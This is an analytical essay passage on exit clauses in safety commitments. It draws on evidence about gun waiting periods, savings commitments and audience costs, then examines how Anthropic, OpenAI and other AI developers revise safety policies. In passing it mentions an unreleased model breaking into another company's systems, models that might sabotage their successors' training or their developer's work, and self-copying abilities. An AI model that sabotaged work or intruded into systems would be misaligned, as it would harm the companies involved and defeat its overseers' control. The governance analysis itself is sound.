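Some American states make people wait, typically for two to seven days, between buying a handgun and collecting it. The wait doesn't depend on why the buyer wants the gun. A target shooter will still want it next week, but someone acting in rage or despair may not.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, compared changes in deaths from 1970 to 2014 in states that adopted waiting periods with changes in other states. They estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by 17 percent, or about 36 a year in an average state. Homicides by other means didn't change significantly, so people don't seem to have switched weapons.

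A state that chooses a waiting period may be changing in other ways that reduce violence. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at 1990 to 1998, when a federal law temporarily forced 19 states to adopt a five-day wait. The estimated reduction was again 17 percent. Over the full period, waiting periods were also associated with a 7 to 11 percent drop in gun suicides, but this finding didn't hold up when they allowed each state its own long-term trend.

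A later study found a much smaller effect on homicide. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, registered their methods in advance and examined how death rates changed in the five years after a law took effect. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 1 percent, with a 95 percent range from a 13 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. The earlier figure of 17 percent lies outside that range. Differences in method may explain part of the gap, because they assumed beforehand that no single law was likely to change deaths by more than about 20 percent either way, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. For gun suicides, they estimated a 2 percent fall and a 71 percent chance of any reduction.

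Other recent work is more favourable on suicide. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county records from 1959 to 2019 and estimated a 12 percent fall in firearm suicides. Each extra day of waiting was associated with a further reduction, as one would expect if the delay itself prevents suicides. But some of their other results are hard to explain. When states repealed their waiting periods, firearm suicides rose by 4.5 percent but suicides by other means rose by 12.6 percent, which suggests that something else was changing in those states. They also report a fall of 14.4 deaths per 100,000 among white people, which is hard to reconcile with their overall figure of 0.92 because white people make up most of the population.

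Arnold and Priestley (2025) estimated a smaller fall in gun suicides, about 5 percent. According to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, they found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. People closer to the border could more easily buy a gun on the other side. A developer facing a long wait to revise a safety commitment could likewise avoid the wait by reinterpreting the existing text.

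RAND (2026), a research organisation, finished a decade of reviewing American gun policy with a report covering 207 studies. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND found moderate evidence, one step below its top rating, that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. RAND rated the evidence on firearm homicides as limited. So a wait of a few days probably prevents some suicides, but its effect on homicide remains in dispute. These estimates already account for any deaths that a wait causes, for example when someone needs a gun quickly for protection, but they don't show how many such deaths there are.

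### Savers and emergency days

Experiments on saving show whether people want it to be hard to back out of their own commitments. In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* (2020), John Beshears and colleagues gave American adults between $50 and $500 to divide between an ordinary account and one that restricted early withdrawals. They randomly set the restriction to a 10 percent penalty, a 20 percent penalty or a complete ban.

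When both accounts paid the same interest, people put more money into the restricted account the harder it was to withdraw early, and over half when early withdrawal was impossible. Some savers evidently expected to misuse a low penalty for early withdrawal. The pattern weakened when the restricted account paid more interest, perhaps because the extra interest also attracted people who didn't want to bind themselves. The deposits don't show whether people who later paid a penalty had better reasons to withdraw than those who left their money alone.

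In *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves*, Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu (2017) tested an exit that people could use only a limited number of times. In one experiment, participants did tedious online tasks each day for a week and earned a bonus if they reached their goal. One group had to work on all seven days and another on any five. A third group had a seven-day goal but could skip up to two days by calling them emergencies, so it also needed to work only five days. In the third group, 53 percent reached the goal, compared with 26 percent of the five-day group and 21 percent of the seven-day group.

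Participants seem to have saved their emergency days because of the label, even though nobody checked whether an emergency was real. This suggests that a developer might behave better under a strict standard with a few named exceptions than under a permanently lower standard. The comparison is limited, however, because a participant who skips a day can make it up tomorrow, whereas one exception may be enough for thieves to steal a model.

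### When an explanation costs something

Having to write a public explanation won't deter a company from dropping a commitment for convenience, because it can write one in an afternoon. But it might be deterred by the audience cost, the loss of support or trust that people suffer when they publicly go back on a commitment.

Suppose an abandoner would gain 10 from a revision but suffer an audience cost of 20 if outsiders exposed its reason as false. It would be deterred only if the chance of exposure were greater than one half. That is plausible if the company says a particular test showed its safeguard to be useless, because other engineers can repeat the test. If the company says only that its thinking has evolved, outsiders have no specific claim to check. An honest updater that cites a test risks little unless the test was faulty, so giving a checkable explanation is riskier for the abandoner.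 But if the audience punishes every change regardless of the reason, publicity imposes the same penalty on both.

Political scientists have noticed the same dependence on checking. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public can't reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy succeeded. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimates these costs from real disputes between states, also finds that a free press is an important influence on their size.

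### What voters punish

Tomz (2007) produced the first direct evidence of audience costs in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. In his survey experiments, Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to send troops but didn't. The outcome was the same, but approval was 16 percentage points lower for the president who had made the threat. The gap was larger when he had escalated further before backing down.

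Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, point out that only one of these two presidents threatened war. Some respondents may have penalized him for making the threat, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost, and not for dropping it. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also questions whether earlier experiments isolated the penalty for inconsistency. The 16 points are therefore probably an overestimate of how much people care about broken commitments as such.

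People may even welcome a broken commitment if keeping it would have cost them money. Clark reports in *Trade Rage* that Americans disapproved when a president threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down, apparently because they didn't want to pay higher prices. Customers waiting for a new AI model could likewise welcome a developer breaking its commitment to pause.

In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues extended Tomz's design to promises of restraint, which are closer to safety commitments. In 2014 they randomly assigned 2,226 people recruited online to one of six versions of the story. In some versions the president promised to stay out of the war and then sent troops. In others he changed course after getting new information about American interests, and military experts agreed with the change.

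| What the president first said | What he did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| The US will send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US will send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for breaking the threat and 12 for breaking the promise of restraint. Levy and colleagues suggest one reason is that the threat named the event that would trigger it, while the promise to stay out named no conditions, so people could read it as applying only for the time being. People were also more inclined to assume that the president who broke the promise had learned something new, even when the story didn't mention any new information. If that explanation is right, an if-then commitment with a stated threshold should be harder to break quietly than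 a general promise to be careful.

### New information, or the claim of it

In the same experiment, a president who made a threat and then dropped it because of new information won 65 percent approval, 14 points more than a president who had stayed out all along. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had tested the same explanation in 2012. Levy and colleagues report that approval in that study was 39 percent for a president who backed down citing new information and 33 percent for one who never got involved, a difference that was not statistically significant.

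Audiences don't seem to punish every change, which may be good news for people who change their position honestly. But Levy's experiment can't show whether respondents would have noticed a false claim. The story presented the new information as fact, and respondents had no reason to doubt it and no way to check it.

Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, comes closer to testing the claim alone. In one experiment, 1,078 Americans read about a member of Congress who had changed position on a patent bill. In some versions the politician explained the switch. Robison combined respondents' ratings of the politician into a single score and compared each version with one that didn't mention the politician's record on the bill:

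| What respondents read | Difference in rating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Changed position, no explanation | −0.40 |
| Changed position, citing new information | −0.04 |
| Changed position, citing personal conscience | −0.15 |
| Accused of changing position, cleared by fact-checkers | −0.28 |

Citing new information removed almost the entire penalty for the switch. Respondents never learned which side of the bill the politician was on, so they can't have forgiven the switch because they agreed with the new position. Those who read the new-information explanation largely forgave the politician even though they thought political motives, such as winning re-election, mattered more to the switch than the politician's own policy views.

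The politician whom fact-checkers had cleared of switching scored worse than the one who had switched and cited new information. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but the cleared politician's rating was clearly below the baseline, which means publicity hurt someone who had done nothing inconsistent.

Some explanations work less well. In Robison's other experiment, 1,550 people read about a candidate who had switched sides on an immigration bill. An appeal to fairness halved the penalty for switching, while an explanation that weighed the bill's good and bad effects barely reduced it. But *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports that a president could reduce the penalty for backing down just by saying it was in the national interest, even among people who distrusted him.

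These experiments suggest that claiming to have new information is often enough. That is bad for the pass ratio, because someone who abandons a commitment for convenience can make the claim as easily as someone who has honestly changed their mind. However, Robison's respondents heard only the politician's side, while real politicians have opponents who dispute their explanations. A company's rivals and critics may also dispute its explanations if it releases enough information for them to do so.

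### Defending a mistaken promise

Publicity can also hold people to commitments they should drop. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, measured approval for every outcome of a crisis, including war. They found that the approval a president loses by backing down can be large compared with what he loses by fighting. So a president who has come to think a war would be a mistake may still find it politically safer to fight.

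The same pressure can be useful when the commitment is sound. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* finds that larger audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because its opponents know it will stand firm, but would make the world more peaceful overall by discouraging others from challenging it. A security standard could benefit in a similar way if rivals believed that its author couldn't easily drop it, but the pressure to keep it would be just as strong if it turned out to be useless.

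Someone who would be harmed by openly changing course may redefine the promise instead. Levy and colleagues recall that Abraham Lincoln declared in his first inaugural address in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. After the attack on Fort Sumter, he wrote that he had no purpose to invade Virginia, "as I understand the word invasion". Two months later he authorised an offensive there. The attack on Fort Sumter was a real change in circumstances and probably a good reason to revise the promise, but he first tried to keep its wording. A company that has boasted that it will never weaken its policy has a similar incentive to redefine "weaken".

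### From voters and savers to companies

The evidence on gun waiting periods gives little support to the idea that a short delay would make a board reconsider. A wait of a few days, if it works, gives a gun buyer's mood time to pass. Competition between AI developers has already lasted for years, and a company can plan around a wait it knows about in advance. The argument about an expiring launch advantage doesn't rely on moods, but it requires a wait of months.

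The savings results probably transfer even less well to developers. Savers choose an account that is hard to leave because they expect to benefit from being unable to spend the money. If a developer drops a security standard, much of the harm falls on other people, so the developer has less reason to want a commitment that is hard to drop. The finding that people seek strict commitments is therefore no reason to expect companies to do so unprompted.

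Audience costs may affect companies, but the size of the effect is hard to infer from surveys. Respondents can disapprove of a president without doing anything, whereas a customer's disapproval affects a developer only if the customer switches to another product. Investors may approve of a faster launch. Employees and regulators can do more damage to a company than an ordinary voter can to a president, and some of them know enough to question its reasons. A 22-point fall in a president's approval therefore can't be used to estimate a company's lost sales or staff.

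People's leniency toward unverified claims seems more likely to extend to AI developers. Most people know no more about model security than Robison's respondents knew about the patent bill, and a developer can truthfully say that it has learned something new in almost any year. Researchers could test this more directly by showing people a developer's explanation for dropping a safeguard and varying whether independent engineers confirmed it, contradicted it or had no access to the evidence. If approval fell only when the engineers contradicted the explanation, a developer with a weak case would do best to deny them access to the evidence.

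## What ways out do AI developers' safety policies contain?

AI developers that write exit clauses into their safety policies often promise to explain changes publicly, but rarely promise to wait before making them. The most contested clauses let a developer relax its safeguards, or not adopt them at all, if a competitor is moving ahead without safeguards.

### From an admission to an emergency footnote

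In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, published guidance on AI developers' safety policies. It suggested wording for developers who feared that they would slow down while others rushed ahead. Under this wording, a developer could continue scaling (training ever more capable models) if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous, but it had to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

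That admission hurts an honest developer as much as a dishonest one, but it prevents a company from redefining "safe" to fit its new practice. The original standard stays in place, and outsiders can see that the company is falling short of it.

Anthropic published its first policy in the same month. According to its announcement, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's scaling outpaces its safety work. Under a footnote, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, but only in consultation with governments. The footnote's example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help to stop it.

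Version 2, from October 2024, had a much wider exit. In its summary of version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote in section 7.1.7, on policy changes, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to urge the US government to regulate.

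The trigger had changed from a rogue state to any careless competitor, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first. The admission was also milder than METR's, because a company can acknowledge that AI as a whole is risky without saying its own work is unsafe.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by the 2026 rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise it to remove key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. That describes version 2 better than version 1, whose footnote covered only an emergency. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so, and concedes that Anthropic had partly done this. However, readers can easily miss a condition in a footnote when the summary gives the promise without it.

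### How Appendix A reverses the default

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company explained, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its own duties to delay are now in Appendix A and apply only in stated scenarios.

In one scenario, Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

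In another scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises in the appendix to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

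Under version 2, the duty applied unless a rival's conduct gave Anthropic grounds to relax it. Under Appendix A, the duty begins only once Anthropic has evidence about its rivals. For a highly capable model, the two versions compare as follows:

| What Anthropic knows | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | Must have the required safeguards | Must have a strong safety argument, or delay |
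| Every close rival clearly has strong safeguards | Must have the required safeguards | Must match or exceed its rivals, or delay |
| A close rival clearly has weak safeguards | May lower its requirements | No duty to delay |
| It can't tell | Must have the required safeguards | No duty to delay |

The last row may matter most, because Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies. The second duty applies only if there is strong evidence about all of Anthropic's rivals, so one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from it.

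After version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* came out, Anthropic (2026) added a clarification that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Version 3.4 adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this wording still allows it to decide against a pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also set a minimum, similar to the fixed one in the savings model. For AI models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, whatever its rivals did. Unlike the saver, Anthropic can change this minimum.

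### A trigger that moved

Both duties to delay apply only if a model is "highly capable", so changing the definition of that term changes when they apply. In February 2026, the term meant a model that could produce two years' worth of AI progress in one year, measured against the pace of 2018 to 2024.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) replaced this with two alternative tests. One is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is met if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and that help is plausibly the reason. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain.

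In July, version 3.4 excluded cases where progress is far faster than it would be without AI but its overall pace is constant or slowing. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating, whereas the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. It added that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The reasoning is plausible, but the change also left fewer situations in which a duty to delay could arise.

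The exact wording soon mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed this threshold by 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

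On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and had judged a day earlier that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Under Appendix A, these depend largely on the company's rivals. The appendix doesn't require a delay if Anthropic has neither clear evidence that it is far ahead nor strong evidence that every close rival is careful.

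On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hoped to formalise them over time. Until Anthropic does so, it can end them at any time.

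### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had the most detailed clause about rivals. It applied when another developer built or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then adjust the safeguards it required in that area of capability, on these conditions:

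- OpenAI judged that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledged that it was making the adjustment.
- It kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shared information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's version 2 because OpenAI could not act on a forecast of what a rival was about to do, and it could not lower its safeguards to the rival's level. But OpenAI decided for itself whether it had met the conditions.

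In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. It could therefore loosen some of those practices without changing the document it wrote for regulators.

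Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was much vaguer. The company presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify any event that would release it from the protocols, or promise to announce when it was relying on this exception.

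Meta's 2025 framework called for halting development of a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. On the natural reading, a model no longer meets that threshold once a rival releases another that can do the same. Meta could then continue development without relaxing the threshold or announcing a change, even though its model would be just as capable as before.

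xAI's 2025 framework weighed benefits. The company could release a model despite a bad result on a risk test if it expected the benefits to be greater, for example because the model would help people who defend computer systems more than people who attack them. This can be a good reason, but the company that estimates the benefits also earns money from the release.

### Rivals and new evidence

Anthropic has also revised its policy for reasons unrelated to rivals. In version 2 of the policy, it stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and operate independently, because it no longer thought that such abilities required them. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using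 a model without its protections, and that they were more likely to do so by tricking its filters than by stealing it.

Critics can dispute these arguments on their merits. If Anthropic is right that the safeguards did little, dropping them makes nobody less safe. A clause about rivals, however, lets a developer drop a safeguard because a competitor has none, even when the safeguard works and the danger is real.

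A developer's claims about a rival are also harder to check than claims about its own safeguards. The developer can publish tests of a safeguard for others to repeat, but it may know little about a rival's security and has a reason to assume the worst. A rival is also more likely to improve than a useless safeguard is, so a clause about rivals should restore the original duty when the rival becomes more careful. OpenAI's 2025 clause set no date or condition for restoring it.

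Two questions from treaty law, whether a change was foreseen and whether the party citing it helped cause it, reveal further gaps in these clauses. Developers foresaw competition when they made their promises, so a close rival is hardly an unexpected change. They may also have added to that competition, since releasing a stronger model pushes competitors to hurry. None of the clauses bars a developer from invoking it in response to a race that the developer itself sped up.

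Developers can also use new evidence as an excuse to loosen a commitment. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that its latest round had been three days late. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. That may be correct, but much of the evidence for the change was the company's own difficulty in keeping to the original schedule.

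### How marginal risk can release every developer

Clauses about rivals usually depend on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what the others already impose. Each developer can be right that its own marginal risk is small even when the total risk from all of them is large.

Suppose five developers have equally capable models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and an attacker will use whichever model is unprotected. The chance of an attack is 1 percent a year if all five keep their safeguards and 10 percent if even one does not. While all five keep their safeguards, no developer can argue that dropping its own would add little risk, because doing so would raise the annual chance of an attack by 9 percentage points.

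Then one of them drops its safeguards. The other four would add no further risk by doing the same, so a clause based on marginal risk allows all four to do so. Once they have, even the first developer can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would not reduce the risk. The risk returns to 1 percent only if all five restore theirs.

If a clause also covers rivals that are only about to become dangerous, as version 2 of Anthropic's policy did, developers can invoke it before any rival has become dangerous. Each can cite its forecast of what the others will do, and when they all act on their forecasts, the forecasts come true.

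Parfit discusses a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone makes no difference.

The argument from marginal risk is much weaker when each model is a separate hazard, such as when it might sabotage the work its own developer gives it. Suppose each careless developer creates an independent 5 percent chance of disaster. Four of them create an 18.5 percent chance, and a fifth raises it to 22.6 percent, adding nearly as much risk as if it were the only one. A developer that cites a rival's carelessness should therefore have to show that the two risks are substitutes and that its own model is no more capable than the rival's, since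 a more capable model would offer attackers something new.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival slows the decline in safeguards but doesn't stop it. For example, five developers might have safeguards rated 10 out of 10 when a sixth releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated 4. If all five had OpenAI's clause and judged that going lower would add no meaningful risk, they could all settle just above 4. A seventh developer with safeguards rated 2 would let them drop again.

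In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would "set the pace". If every developer considers only marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what others' models already pose, then the weakest developer's protections also determine how much protection the rest provide. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

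The reasoning has some merit, though. In the first example, a developer that is the only one to keep its safeguards bears their burden without preventing any attacks. If it also falls behind, it may lose its influence over how others build AI. But a clause written for this situation also makes it more likely.

Appendix A partly addresses this, because it gives Anthropic duties when its rivals are careful. If two leading companies adopted the appendix and each could show the other that its safeguards were strong, both would have to keep them. If neither could show this, neither would have a duty to delay, and each could keep citing the other as a reason not to. The outcome depends on whether they can show each other their safeguards without revealing secrets.

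Version 3.0 also made marginal-risk decisions harder to approve. Anthropic justifies going ahead in regular Risk Reports, which normally need approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic set up the Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could choose a majority of its directors. Where Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and promote regulation. These requirements are a real check on the decision, though the trustees probably know no more about rivals' safeguards than the executives do.

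An agreement that bound every developer at once would remove the excuse. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, comes closer to this than a policy that one company writes for itself. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It isn't clear that the accord sets any terms for leaving. Because it is voluntary, a company could stop following it without telling the other five, unlike most states leaving a treaty.

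### Who can change the text

A developer that doesn't meet the conditions of its escape clause can still amend its policy. The revision clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies differ mainly in who has to agree:

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same | Not specified; an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals |
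| Who approves | Board | Board | Company leadership, under the oversight of a board committee |
| Who only advises | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group |
| Notice | New text public before it takes effect | New text public on or before the day it takes effect | None specified |
| Record | Change log | Change log | Change log |

The Trust can block a decision to proceed that rests mainly on marginal risk, and since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. But the board only has to consult the Trust about changes to the policy, so the directors could remove those powers against its advice. Its main protection against this is its power over who sits on the board.

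Anthropic's changed notice rule lets the company announce a weaker standard and rely on it the same day, whereas version 2 required it to publish by the day before. The difference is only a day, but it means that a company trying to launch ahead of a rival would lose none of its advantage by following the procedure. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4, still the latest in mid-November.

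Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", and argues that people should judge each revision on its merits. Neither company's revision clause makes it harder to change a policy for bad reasons. The same people approve corrections and retreats through the same steps, and neither clause requires evidence or a statement from anyone outside the company.

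Anthropic can also change its practices without amending the policy's text. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which the policy doesn't require the officer to publish. The officer also helps propose amendments, and so can choose between amending a rule and reinterpreting it. Anthropic may also depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report if it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, generally in the next report. Because reports appear every three to six months, outsiders may learn of a change months after it happens.

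The formal record of revisions is better. Some laws now require developers to disclose revisions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to its safety policy since the previous report. Anthropic's website offers redlines (marked-up copies showing every change) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of the policy, but lists none for version 3.0, the largest rewrite.

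Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, which the company distinguishes from hard commitments. Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making these goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This comes close to ruling out abandoning goals for convenience, but it covers only the roadmap's goals, and Anthropic judges its own compliance.

The company also keeps the original wording of goals it has completed or significantly changed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a February 2026 goal to find ways around its own filters at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward programme combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system's results with the hackers'. Because the original wording remains, readers can compare the result with the goal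 Anthropic set.

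## Were the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI honest updating or convenient abandonment?

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their safety rules in 2026 and published their reasons. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, with no incident forcing it to act. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its framework, weeks after one of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems. The two cases should be judged separately because Anthropic loosened its promises about future models, while OpenAI mostly tightened its practice.

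### What Anthropic changed and what it kept

Anthropic's old policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 the company put ASL-3 into effect, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, but people generally took ASL-4 to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. If a model reached the next threshold before the safeguards were ready, the policy required Anthropic to pause.

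Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that duty and moved protection against state-backed hackers into the recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, who assessed the new version for the research institute GovAI, list some less noticed cuts. Anthropic no longer promises an "affirmative case", a written argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, once a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It also dropped nuclear and radiological risks from the policy without explanation.

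Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, the anonymous channel through which staff can report violations, and the yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It added Risk Reports, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and a new risk category for models that might sabotage the training of their successors. The revision did not immediately remove any protection from existing models, but it reduced what Anthropic had committed to do for models it had not yet built.

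Anthropic blamed a combination of ambiguous test results, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and higher safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone. It could have made the levels it had not yet defined easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the rewrite, which he had pushed for since February 2025. He gave flaws in the policy's design as his main reason, and he doesn't present the rewrite as a response to sudden bad news. By 2026, he no longer regarded the slow progress of regulation as new information.

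One flaw was that the promise to pause put pressure on the judgements that would trigger it. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have halted Anthropic's main business. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted its assessors to be free of that pressure. The same problem affects any if-then commitment when whoever made it also decides whether the condition has been met, and it gets worse the more they stand to lose.

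A company could keep the pause and relieve the pressure by letting outsiders make the decision. Karnofsky thought in February that suitable reviewers were hard to find, because they would need access to secrets but no ties to Anthropic, whose employees know many people in AI safety and could become major donors to the field's nonprofits. That obstacle has since become smaller. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles an employee's.

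Karnofsky also thought the higher targets were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be ready for state-backed hackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would amount to a pause. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope for more time. ASL-3 had worked better because it was difficult but possible. Many teams had to cooperate to build filters that users can't easily trick, and he credits the policy with getting them to cooperate.

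Anthropic supported this point with a RAND report that describes SL5, the highest of its five security levels, as "currently not possible". But the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations was SL4. The quotation is good evidence against promising SL5 but weaker evidence against promising SL4.

The most important new information was about what Karnofsky calls the grey zone, where a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Early supporters of these policies had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous, so that a company could stop, publish the results and persuade governments to act. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Stronger models come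 out before such trials finish.

A company that paused while unsure whether its model was dangerous would be asking others to follow it on evidence that persuades few people. Karnofsky expected such a company to look alarmist while its rivals found it easier to raise money and hire, and he is probably right. But that uncertainty doesn't justify going ahead with the model, and a cautious policy could treat an unresolved test as a reason to wait.

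Anthropic could have kept its promise until the last moment and then used the escape clause in version 2, but Karnofsky preferred to revise early. He argued that waiting would have forced staff to work to two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and the other around whatever would make the risk very low. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. He thought other companies would learn from it that they could scrap such a commitment once it became inconvenient, and that a revision explained in advance would set a better example.

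Williams and Freund similarly thought that dropping the promise openly was the best of three options for Anthropic. If it had paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its models added.

Revising early also gave Anthropic more freedom than the escape clause, which applied only if a rival was careless. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first. Appendix A limits crossing first only where Anthropic clearly leads with a "highly capable" model. Karnofsky's reasons for revising early therefore don't fully explain why the new terms had to be looser than the old exception.

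### What staff had said the policy meant

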